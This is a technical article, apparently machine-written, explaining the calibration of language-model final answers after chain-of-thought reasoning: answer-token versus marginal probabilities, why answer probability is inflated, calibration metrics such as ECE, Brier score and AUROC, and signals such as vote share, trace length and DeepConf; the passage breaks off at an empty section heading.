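# Calibration of final answers reached after chain-of-thought reasoning

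## What is being predicted when a model reasons before it answers

Calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a language model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A user or program can use calibrated confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a person or a stronger model.

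When a model answers immediately, an obvious measure of its confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of a single letter. Many current models first write a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, which is the text, sometimes very long, between the question and the final answer. Two runs of the same model on the same question may produce different traces that lead to different answers. Several probabilities could then be called the model's "confidence", and they can differ widely.

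### From question to trace to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until a special token ends the response. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the procedure favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

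Here x is the question, r is the trace and a is the final answer. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) split each response at the marker that current reasoning models use to end their thinking segment. Everything up to the marker is r, and everything after it is a. Older models reason only when a prompt leads them to. For these models, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used the text after "The answer is" as the answer in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Both splits are conventions for reading the text, since the model generates r and a by the same mechanism in one continuous sequence of tokens.

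The model produces a particular trace r with probability p(r|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the trace's tokens. With the question and that trace as its input, it then ends on answer a with probability p(a|x,r). To find how likely the model is to end on a by any route, one adds up the routes:

p(a|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) · p(a|x,r)

The sum runs over every trace r the model could produce. Each trace contributes the probability of a given that trace, multiplied by the probability of the trace. Statisticians call this marginalization, and they call r a latent variable, meaning a quantity that affects the outcome but does not appear in the final probability. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) treats chain-of-thought methods in general as models of this form.

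Nobody can compute the sum directly, because the number of possible traces grows exponentially with their length, as Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10^400 different traces of 100 tokens. But one can estimate p(a|x) by sampling many responses and calculating the fraction that end on a, called the *vote share*. Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced, samples many traces in this way and returns the most common final answer.

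The letter a must stand for an answer, whatever its wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer, but counting exact strings would split the support for Paris three ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a "collapsing function", which assigns each response to a class of equivalent answers. In their experiments, a strong language model does this by extracting a short standard answer from each response. The probability of a class is then the sum of the probabilities of its strings. This step is nearly trivial for arithmetic but a serious difficulty for proofs and computer programs, where one solution can take many forms.

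### Three numbers

The *answer-token probability*, p(a|x,r), is the probability of the final answer a given the question x and one particular trace r. If the answer is several tokens long, it is the product of their probabilities. The model computes it while producing the answer, so it requires no extra computation. It measures only how firmly this trace leads to this answer. In the limiting case that Phan and colleagues work with, the trace already states the answer, so p(a|x,r) is 1 for that answer and 0 for every other.

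The *marginal answer probability* is p(a|x), the result of the sum above. It describes the model's behaviour on the question as a whole. A single response shows only one trace, so it reveals little about this probability.

The probability that the answer is correct is a different sort of quantity, because it depends on whether the answer matches the world or an answer key. The answer-token probability and the marginal answer probability are defined without reference to correctness, so someone could compute both exactly for a question that nobody knows how to answer.

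The probability that a model outputs a statement is easy to confuse with the probability that the statement is true. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that using output probabilities as the probabilities of events assumes that what people say is equivalent to what is true. Their example is a biased coin, which we can suppose lands heads 70% of the time. A model that reproduces the statistics of text will say "heads" as often as writers do in similar passages, which may be more or less than 70%. A model optimized to predict the next toss correctly as often as possible should say "heads" with probability 1. Only a model that writes out the chance of heads as a number should be expected to produce 0.7. Wagner and Abend conclude that developers should have models state probabilities in their text. This conclusion is open to dispute, because output probabilities might track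 the truth in practice even though nothing in their definition requires it. Experiments show that whether they do depends on the kind of model and on whether it reasons first.

Some discussions also include a fourth quantity, the probability of the entire response, p(r|x) · p(a|x,r). It is a poor confidence score because most tokens in a trace are there for grammar and have little bearing on the answer, and because the product shrinks with every token. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.13. If the same reasoning took 400 such tokens, the probability would be about 0.02.

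### An example

Suppose a question has three candidate answers, A, B and C, and 60% of the model's traces end on A, 30% on B and 10% on C. After a trace that ends on A, the model assigns A an answer-token probability of 0.98. It assigns B 0.97 after a trace that ends on B, and C 0.95 after a trace that ends on C. In each case, the remaining probability is split evenly between the other two answers.

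| Traces that end on | Share of traces | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| Marginal answer probability | | 0.595 | 0.2995 | 0.1055 |

The marginal probability of A is 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.015 + 0.10 × 0.025 = 0.595, and the other two are calculated the same way. Someone who looks at one response can't see these marginals, only a trace and the answer-token probability at its end, which is 0.98, 0.97 or 0.95. The average of that probability over traces is 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.974. A response that ends on C shows a probability of 0.95 for an answer that the model reaches about one time in ten.

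The table does not show which answer is correct, so it would be the same for any correct answer, even if that answer were D and the model never produced it.

### Which event the score should predict

Because a model's answer can change from run to run, a confidence score may refer to any of three probabilities. It may be the probability that the current response is correct. It may be the probability that the *plurality answer* is correct, meaning the answer that the most sampled traces end on, which a system returns if it samples repeatedly and takes a vote. Or it may be the probability that a new response would be correct, which is the *expected accuracy* on the question. Expected accuracy equals p(a*|x), the marginal probability of the correct answer a*, but the person who wants the score can't compute it directly from this formula because they don't know a*.

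In the example, suppose that the response in hand ended on B.

| Correct answer | This response (B) | Plurality answer (A) | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | 0.595 |
| B | right | wrong | 0.2995 |
| C | wrong | wrong | 0.1055 |
| None of these | wrong | wrong | 0 |

Researchers have drawn these distinctions under various names. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "response calibration" when the target is the correctness of one sampled output and "capability calibration" when the target is expected accuracy. The ideal score for a single output is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong, while the ideal score for capability is a fraction that is the same for every response to the question. Under squared error, the two losses differ by the variance of correctness across responses. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues,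 2026) ties the difference to when a model states its confidence. Before the trace, the model has only the question, so the sensible target is the chance of solving it. After the trace, the model also has a particular solution, which may contain a visible error or a convincing check, and the sensible target is whether that solution is right. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes uncertainty given only the question from uncertainty given the question and one realized trace.

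Expected accuracy on a question does not determine whether the plurality answer is right. Suppose that 40% of responses are correct. The vote fails if the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, but succeeds if they split evenly among three wrong answers, since each then gets only 20%. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) makes the general point that identical records of correct and incorrect responses can imply different voting accuracies, because such records do not show whether the errors coincide.

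Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, computes three separate quantities from 50 responses per question: the vote share of the majority answer, the fraction of responses that are correct, and whether the majority answer is correct. If 30 responses give A, 15 give B and 5 give C, and B is correct, then the vote share is 0.6, the fraction correct is 0.3, and the majority answer is wrong. Ding treats the vote share as a score to be tested and does not call it a calibrated probability. One reason is that, with four options, the leading answer must receive at least a quarter of the votes even if the model guesses at random.

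Whether a score is calibrated depends on which event it predicts. Suppose a model has the marginals of the example on every question in a large set, and that these marginals exactly match how often each answer is correct. The leading answer is then correct on 59.5% of the questions, the runner-up on 29.95% and the last on 10.55%. A score of 0.595 is right as a forecast that the plurality answer is correct, but too high as a forecast that a fresh response will be correct, because that response might end on any of the three answers. The chance that it ends on the correct one is 0.595² + 0.2995² + 0.1055², or about 0.455. Once a response exists, the right score is 0.595 if it ended on A and 0.2995 if it ended on B. Good calibration for one of these events therefore does not establish good calibration for another.

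### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) set out the standard definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a study of image and text classifiers that predates today's language models. A score is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at confidence 0.8 should be correct. This is a property of groups of predictions, so a single right or wrong answer doesn't refute a confidence of 0.8. Calibration also depends on the set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on mathematics.

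Ten answers are enough to show how the usual measures work, though a real evaluation needs far more. Five have confidence 0.9, and four of those are correct. The other five have confidence 0.6, and two of those are correct. Overall accuracy is 6 out of 10.

A *reliability diagram* groups answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and here both points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), lie below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues note, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a few answers.

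*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. In the example the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, each bin holds half the answers, and the ECE is 0.15. Lower is better. The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so an ECE alone does not reveal whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The number of bins is also a free choice (Li, Liu and colleagues use 20), and two ECE values are comparable only if the binning is the same.

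The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't use bins, and lower is again better. An answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while an answer at 0.6 adds 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

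*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six correct answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 of them and the two are tied in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

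Giving the same ten answers different scores brings out how loosely these measures hang together. The ECE column uses ten bins of equal width.

| Scores for the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one group of five, 0.6 for the other | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 for the same two groups | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 for each correct answer, 0.97 for each wrong one | 0.38 | 0.376 | 1.00 |
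| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The scores of 0.99 and 0.97 separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they are badly calibrated because they imply that nearly every answer is correct. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order does not affect it, as the first two rows also show. For this reason, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC to compare confidence signals that are not on a common scale. Badly scaled scores can often be corrected by using answers of known correctness to learn a function that maps raw scores to calibrated ones. Guo and colleagues compare several such methods. The correction works only as long as new questions resemble those used to learn the function.

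The constant score of 0.6 has the opposite fault. Its ECE is zero because it equals the mean accuracy, but it doesn't help in deciding which of the ten answers to trust. Finlay and colleagues warn about this case, as do Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and both groups report AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE. In the table, the constant has a worse Brier score than the two-group scores of 0.9 and 0.6, even though only the constant is calibrated.

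A confidence score can have a good ECE and a good AUROC without distinguishing right from wrong responses to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulation of 100,000 questions in which the score depends only on how easy the question is. That score reaches a perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. It ranks answers well because most correct answers belong to easy questions and most wrong ones to hard questions, but it would rate two conflicting responses to the same question equally. This is ideal for forecasting expected accuracy, but a user judging whether a particular response is right most needs a score that depends on the response itself. Only a comparison among responses to the same question would expose this fault.

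### Kinds of model

Whether a model's probabilities are related to the truth depends heavily on its training. A *base model* has learned only to give high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large collection of documents. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further to follow instructions, first on example responses and then often on human preferences. A *reasoning-trained model* has learned to write a long reasoning trace before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning, in which each response the model produces receives a reward and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

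For questions with checkable answers, the usual form of training is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), named in *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier methods scored responses with a second model trained to imitate human preferences. RLVR instead uses a program that checks the final answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing if it is wrong.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows how the kinds of model relate, because the team built several from one base model and published every stage. The Think version learned from examples with long traces, then from preferences between pairs of responses, then by RLVR. The Instruct version went through the same kinds of stage, but with data that favour short, direct replies and no thinking trace. The RL-Zero version went straight from the base model to RLVR. The labels therefore don't mark strict divisions, since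 an instruction-tuned model may have had some RLVR and can still write a chain of thought if prompted to.

Wagner and Abend observe that pretraining fits a whole distribution over possible continuations, whereas a reward applies to one output at a time. Under plain RLVR, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model reaches it in nearly every run or in one run out of ten, and a wrong answer with an answer-token probability of 0.99 is penalized no more than one at 0.4.

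## Why the answer's token probability after one reasoning trace runs too high

A reasoning trace usually reaches its conclusion before the final answer begins. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) gives an example from a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The correct answer to the question was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 inches with or without reasoning first. Welch and colleagues computed the probability of that wrong answer after each token of the trace. The probability rose sharply as the trace converged on 3 inches, and ended higher than it was without reasoning.

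When the model produces its answer, its input already contains reasoning that leads to 3 inches. Writers rarely argue for one number and then report another, so a model trained on their text gives every other answer a very low probability. The same thing would happen after a correct argument for 2 inches. Most of the uncertainty lay earlier, at points where sampling could have picked a different token and sent the reasoning another way. The answer token's probability is conditioned on all of those choices, so it measures how well the answer agrees with this trace, not whether the trace is right. Welch and colleagues call this effect *implicit answer conditioning*.

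Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, provide a formula that expresses its size. It gives the share of an answer's surprisal (its negative log-probability) that a trace removes. For an answer of one token, this is

share removed = [log₂ p(a|x,r) − log₂ p₀(a|x)] / [−log₂ p₀(a|x)]

where p₀(a|x) is the probability of the answer with no trace at all. An answer that goes from a probability of 0.25 to 0.98 goes from 2 bits of surprisal to 0.03 bits, so the trace has removed 98.5% of it. The formula gives the same result whether the answer is right or wrong.

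### The inequality behind the effect

The answer-token probability is also too high in a precise mathematical sense. For any trace r and any answer a, the probability of a cannot exceed the probability of the leading answer after that trace:

p(a|x,r) ≤ max_b p(b|x,r)

Now average both sides over all traces, weighting each by its probability p(r|x). The left side becomes the marginal answer probability:

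p(a|x) ≤ Σ_r p(r|x) · max_b p(b|x,r)

The right side is the same for every a, so the inequality also holds for the answer with the highest marginal:

max_a p(a|x) ≤ Σ_r p(r|x) · max_b p(b|x,r)

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function and the average of a convex function is never below the function's value at the average. The two are equal only if the same answer has the highest probability, or ties for it, after every trace.

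In the A/B/C example, the highest marginal probability is 0.595, while the average of the leading probabilities is 0.974. The gap is wide because different traces make different answers highly probable. If every trace stated its answer outright, the average of the leading probabilities would be 1 however the traces were split among the answers.

A similar result holds when the answer is sampled and may not be the leading one. Averaged over many responses, the sampled answer's probability given its trace is Σ_r p(r|x) Σ_a p(a|x,r)², while its marginal probability averages Σ_a p(a|x)². The difference is the variance of p(a|x,r) across traces, summed over answers, so the first average is never lower than the second. In the example, the two averages are 0.949 and 0.455. Both results concern averages, so a trace that doesn't strongly favor one answer can still give the answer a probability below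 its marginal.

This argument doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it shows only that the answer-token probability is inflated relative to the marginal, not that the model is overconfident. If every trace leads to the same wrong answer, the answer-token probability and the marginal are both close to 1, so there is no inflation, but the model is almost as overconfident as possible. Now suppose that a large set of questions all resemble the example and that A is always correct. A vote over many traces would always be right, so 0.974 would be slightly too low as a forecast of the vote's success. But only 59.5% of responses end on A, so 0.974 would be far too high as a forecast that a single response is right.

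For single responses sampled at temperature 1, the inequality means that any average error is toward overconfidence. The chance that such a response is right is the marginal probability of the correct answer. This cannot exceed the highest marginal, and the average leading probability is at least that high. The inequality does not give the size of the error, and it does not apply to a system that always takes the leading answer after the trace. If every trace gave the correct answer a probability of 0.6, that system would be right every time with a confidence of 0.6. Experiments are needed to show how overconfident real models are and whether their answer probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones.

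### Measurements on vision-language models

Welch and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned vision-language models (Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters), with and without a prompt to think step by step. They used four datasets that require different amounts of reasoning. OK-VQA contains questions about pictures that require outside knowledge, MathVista contains math problems with figures, and MMMU-Pro-Vision contains expert-level questions presented as images. Oxford-IIIT Pet, which only requires identifying the breed of a cat or dog, served as a control because reasoning should help little with that task.

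Their main measure is the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR), which, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. To compute it, one discards answers starting with the least confident and tracks the error rate among those that remain. PRR is the improvement over discarding at random, divided by the improvement from a perfect ordering. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score is worse.

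The table gives PRR for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. "Prompted" means the instruction-tuned model with the step-by-step prompt, and "trained" means Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning-trained variant of the same base model. The vote share comes from ten responses per question.

| Dataset | Answer probability, no reasoning | Answer probability, prompted | Answer probability, trained | Vote share, no reasoning | Vote share, prompted | Vote share, trained |
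|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Reasoning made the answer probability a worse guide to correctness on every dataset, whether it raised accuracy (from 63.6% to 70.4% on MathVista with the prompt) or lowered it (from 55.9% to 52.1% on OK-VQA). The starkest case was the reasoning-trained model, which answered 80.3% of MathVista questions correctly but whose answer probabilities ranked those answers barely better than chance. The loss was larger for this model than for the prompted one on three datasets but not on MMMU-Pro-Vision, an exception that Welch and colleagues' description of the loss omits. Agreement, which they describe as robust,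 improved on the three datasets that need knowledge or reasoning, but its PRR fell by half or more on pet breeds.

They divided the questions into four groups: those the model got right both times, those it got wrong both times, those where reasoning turned a wrong answer right, and those where it turned a right answer wrong. The answer probability tended to rise in all four. They also tracked the probability of the eventual answer through each MathVista trace of the prompted 8-billion-parameter model, and the curves were nearly the same for right and wrong answers. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports a similar result for text. As Qwen 2.5 worked through grade-school word problems from GSM8K, its uncertainty about the next token fell by similar amounts in correct and incorrect traces, although the two differed in places.

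An equal rise for every answer would leave their order unchanged, so the loss of ranking must come from differences in the rise between answers. The rise varies partly with how often the trace mentions the answer. In OK-VQA traces from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, answers that the trace mentioned more often had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers. This correlation was positive across all the datasets and prompted models, while vote share and the models' stated confidence had almost no link to the number of mentions.

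Trace length doesn't seem to be the cause. Although a longer trace gives the model more text for its answer to agree with, Welch and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower confidence after they controlled for whether the answer was correct. In a separate experiment on 200 MathVista questions, they asked the 8-billion-parameter model to reason and answer again several times, with all its earlier reasoning and answers in its context. The probability of its answer was already close to 1 after a single round, though its accuracy was not improving.

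### Hiding the answer in the trace

Mentions and confidence could be correlated for another reason, such as easy questions producing both, so Welch and colleagues altered the traces directly. For the 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the 8-billion-parameter model's trace contained its final answer, they replaced every exact occurrence of that answer with a placeholder and recomputed the probability of the same answer. As a control, they hid an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. They ran the same test on MathVista.

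| PRR of the answer probability | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Reasoning, trace intact | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning, answer hidden in the trace | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning, random tokens hidden | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer in the trace recovered 94% of the ranking quality lost to reasoning, while random masking recovered 19%. Accuracy cannot explain the difference, because the same answers were scored in all three reasoning conditions. This is the best evidence that the answer's presence in the trace causes much of the loss, though it concerns only ranking.

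The MathVista result is much weaker. Hiding the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and hiding random tokens made the ranking worse than chance. Welch and colleagues suggest that masking may remove tokens the mathematical argument depends on, which would make the test disturb more than intended. A mathematical trace may also reveal the answer without containing it, since the last equation still determines its result when that result is masked. Peng and colleagues found evidence of such leakage in a different setting, where a model was shown the answer and had to write a trace leading to it. Instructing the model not to reveal the answer reduced the overlap in wording, but the trace still made the answer much easier to predict.

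### Effect on calibration error

ECE measures calibration directly. Across the 16 combinations of four instruction-tuned models and four datasets, prompting the model to reason worsened the ECE of the answer probability in 13. The largest rise was from 0.168 to 0.468, for InternVL3-9B on MMMU-Pro-Vision. The ECE of the vote share improved in all 16. Welch and colleagues also compared these two measures with a third, the model's own report of its confidence. Without reasoning, the answer probability was the best calibrated of the three in 13 combinations; with reasoning, the vote share was the best calibrated in 13.

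The vote share was often the best-calibrated measure, though calibration was poor overall. With reasoning, its ECE for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL ranged from 0.103 on pet breeds to 0.336 on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where Gemma3-4B's reached 0.542. The reasoning-trained model's vote share had a lower ECE, from 0.082 to 0.284, compared with 0.189 to 0.433 for its answer probability.

### The same effect in text-only models

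Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in their training as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off from the same weights. Althoubi fitted a weighted sum of six confidence signals to predict which answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were correct. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the coefficient on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so turning reasoning on made a confident answer count against correctness instead of in its favour.

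This reversal did not appear in the 32-billion-parameter model, where the answer probability had a negative weight both without reasoning (−0.080) and with it (−0.379). Each weight also depends on the other signals in the sum, which here include agreement among samples and trace length, so a negative weight does not establish that the answer probability would predict errors if used alone.

Althoubi also cites a study of hard science questions by Bahuguna (2026), in which responses that disagreed with the majority favored their answers as strongly as those that agreed. Their median margin was 20.52 nats, or odds of roughly 800 million to one. A probability so close to 1 barely distinguishes a lucky trace from an unlucky one. The answer probability can still rank responses well, as it did in experiments with RLCR, a training method for calibrated confidence, but its ECE there was 0.36.

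The trace does not always determine the answer. Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, trained vision-language models to infer which object a person needs and to draw a box around it. In one model trained with rewards only for the box, 15.8% of the newly correct boxes came with reasoning about a different object, 2.4 times the rate before training. Their remedy builds on the finding of Welch and colleagues. Rewarding a high probability for the model's own answer would also reward confident mistakes, so Sun and colleagues instead reward traces that make the reference answer probable. This works during training, when the correct answer is known, but a user who wants a confidence score has no reference answer.

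### Counting tokens on which two models disagree

The answer tokens come too late to show much uncertainty, so the trace before them might give a better score, but simply averaging over the whole trace does not give calibrated confidence. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li and colleagues tested three standard full-sequence scores on eight models and four mathematical benchmarks. The scores had average AUROCs of about 0.73 and average ECEs between 0.327 and 0.424, and most of the scores' values were near the top of the scale.

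Li and colleagues also examined an earlier method that selects the tokens most relevant to the answer and multiplies their probabilities. Replacing each of those probabilities with the same constant generally improved calibration. This suggested that the number of selected tokens had mattered more than their probabilities, so the researchers looked for a better count.

Their method passes the finished trace through a second, smaller model, which computes its own next-token probabilities at each position. If P and Q are the two models' distributions, their disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

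JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A token is *divergent* if this value exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set for each model family on 100 training problems. Confidence is 0.95 for a trace without divergent tokens, falls by 0.09 for each one, and stays at 0.05 from the tenth onwards. This gave an average ECE of 0.130 and an AUROC of 0.753. A variant that also uses the mean token probability had nearly the same ECE, 0.132, and a better AUROC, 0.808.

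The mean token probability had an ECE of 0.445 for Gemma3-27B on MATH-500, where the model was right 89% of the time, and 0.444 for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2025 AIME competition, where it was right 9% of the time. A score that is high nearly everywhere should have a much lower ECE in the first case than in the second. Li and colleagues computed ECE on repeated subsamples, which, given these figures, seem to have contained similar proportions of right and wrong answers. If so, the advantage of counting divergent tokens might be larger or smaller on the full question sets.

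### Trace length

Trace length is far easier to obtain, since it requires neither token probabilities nor a second model. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested it on six reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5, using ten datasets of mostly knowledge and multiple-choice questions. Shorter traces were more often correct. For one of the models, OpenThinker2-32B, length had an average AUROC of 0.728, with a low of 0.616 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and a high of 0.810 on TriviaQA. Length's AUROC was generally within two or three points (on a scale of 100) of that of stated confidence. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the sum of the two standardized signals was the best score in 110 of 120 comparisons.

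Devic and colleagues trace much of this to *forking tokens*, commonly words such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's next-token distribution is typically spread over several options. The number of forking tokens in a trace correlates strongly with the trace's length and works about as well as length as a confidence score. Even counting only the word that performed best on each dataset, usually "maybe", gave OpenThinker2-32B an average AUROC of 0.724.

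Devic and colleagues tested two other explanations for why trace length predicts correctness. The first was that hard questions might produce both long traces and wrong answers. They sorted 10,000 mathematics questions by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings and found that length still predicted correctness within each level. The second was that GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, could teach a model to write longer responses when it is wrong. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong response incurs a smaller penalty per token than a short one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a version that omits the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with standard GRPO and to 0.591 without the division. The division is therefore not needed for the effect, though length remained a weak signal in this model either way.

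Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes informative only after training to reason. Althoubi disputes this, reporting that on MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four non-reasoning ones. Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest value. Althoubi attributes the difference between the two studies to question format. Solutions to open-ended mathematics problems vary greatly in length, and the AUROC for length on these problems was between 0.757 and 0.965. On multiple-choice questions it was between 0.521 and 0.798, a range that includes OpenThinker2-32B's results on nine of the ten datasets Devic and colleagues used. If so, the two sets of results are compatible, but length can be informative without reasoning training.

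Length also has to be rescaled before it can be used as a probability, and it ranks answers less well on some benchmarks than on others. For all eight models in Althoubi's tests, the AUROC of length fell by 0.079 to 0.220 on benchmarks other than MATH-500. Devic and colleagues found that length also does worse on very hard questions. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one across its four benchmarks, but that the lengths overlapped too much for length alone to show whether an individual answer is wrong.

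Other signals may mostly reflect the length of the trace. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on MATH-500, counting hedging expressions gave an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the part that length explains. *SELFDOUBT* instead uses the ratio of hedging to explicit self-checking, on the grounds that length behaves inconsistently across models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* uses how uncertainty changes over the trace, such as its slope, and reaches an AUROC of up to 0.807 on word problems and logic puzzles.

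### Token confidence in a sliding window

An average over a whole trace can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore look at confidence locally. Their method, DeepConf, starts from the k most probable tokens at each position t and defines the token confidence as

C_t = −(1/k) Σ_j log p_t(j)

When the model gives one token nearly all the probability, the other k − 1 candidates have very negative logarithms, which the minus sign in C_t turns into a high value. DeepConf averages C_t over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest window, the mean of its lowest tenth of windows, or its final stretch.

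Fu and colleagues use these scores to choose which traces to count in a vote. With 512 traces per question, they kept the 10% with the most confident endings and weighted the votes by confidence. Compared with a plain vote, this raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on the 2025 HMMT mathematics competition from 69.6% to 83.9%. It raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 97.0% to 99.9%, but lowered it on HMMT from 92.9% to 88.9%. The score evidently carries some information about which traces to trust, but it is not a probability, and improving a vote does not show that it can predict whether a single trace is right.

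Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined what DeepConf's lowest-window score measures, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 16 traces for each of 500 problems from MATH-500 and GSM8K. Mallappa compared only traces for the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty between problems.

| AUROC within problems | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
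| Trace length (shorter is better) | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After controlling for trace length, the confidence score was indistinguishable from chance on both benchmarks. This is partly because token confidence drifts slowly, and the longer it drifts, the lower its minimum is likely to be. When Mallappa extended the measured part of individual long MATH-500 traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the score fell by 0.74. Shuffling the tokens of the same traces, which removes the slow drift but keeps the confidence values, reduced the fall to 0.15. On GSM8K, three quarters of the answered traces were shorter than one window, so the score was mostly the average confidence.

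The same table strengthens the case for length, which predicts correctness even among responses to the same question. But Mallappa's study covers a single small model, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. DeepConf's gains came from larger models on harder problems, where windowed confidence might add information that length does not. Althoubi tested a wider range of models, though with only eight samples per question. Seven ways of weighting votes by confidence signals, each tried on eight models and five benchmarks, gave 280 combinations, and none significantly improved on a plain majority vote. Those tests covered only weighting, so they leave open whether discarding the least confident traces, as DeepConf also does, would help.

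## How chain-of-thought prompting changes calibration in instruction-tuned models

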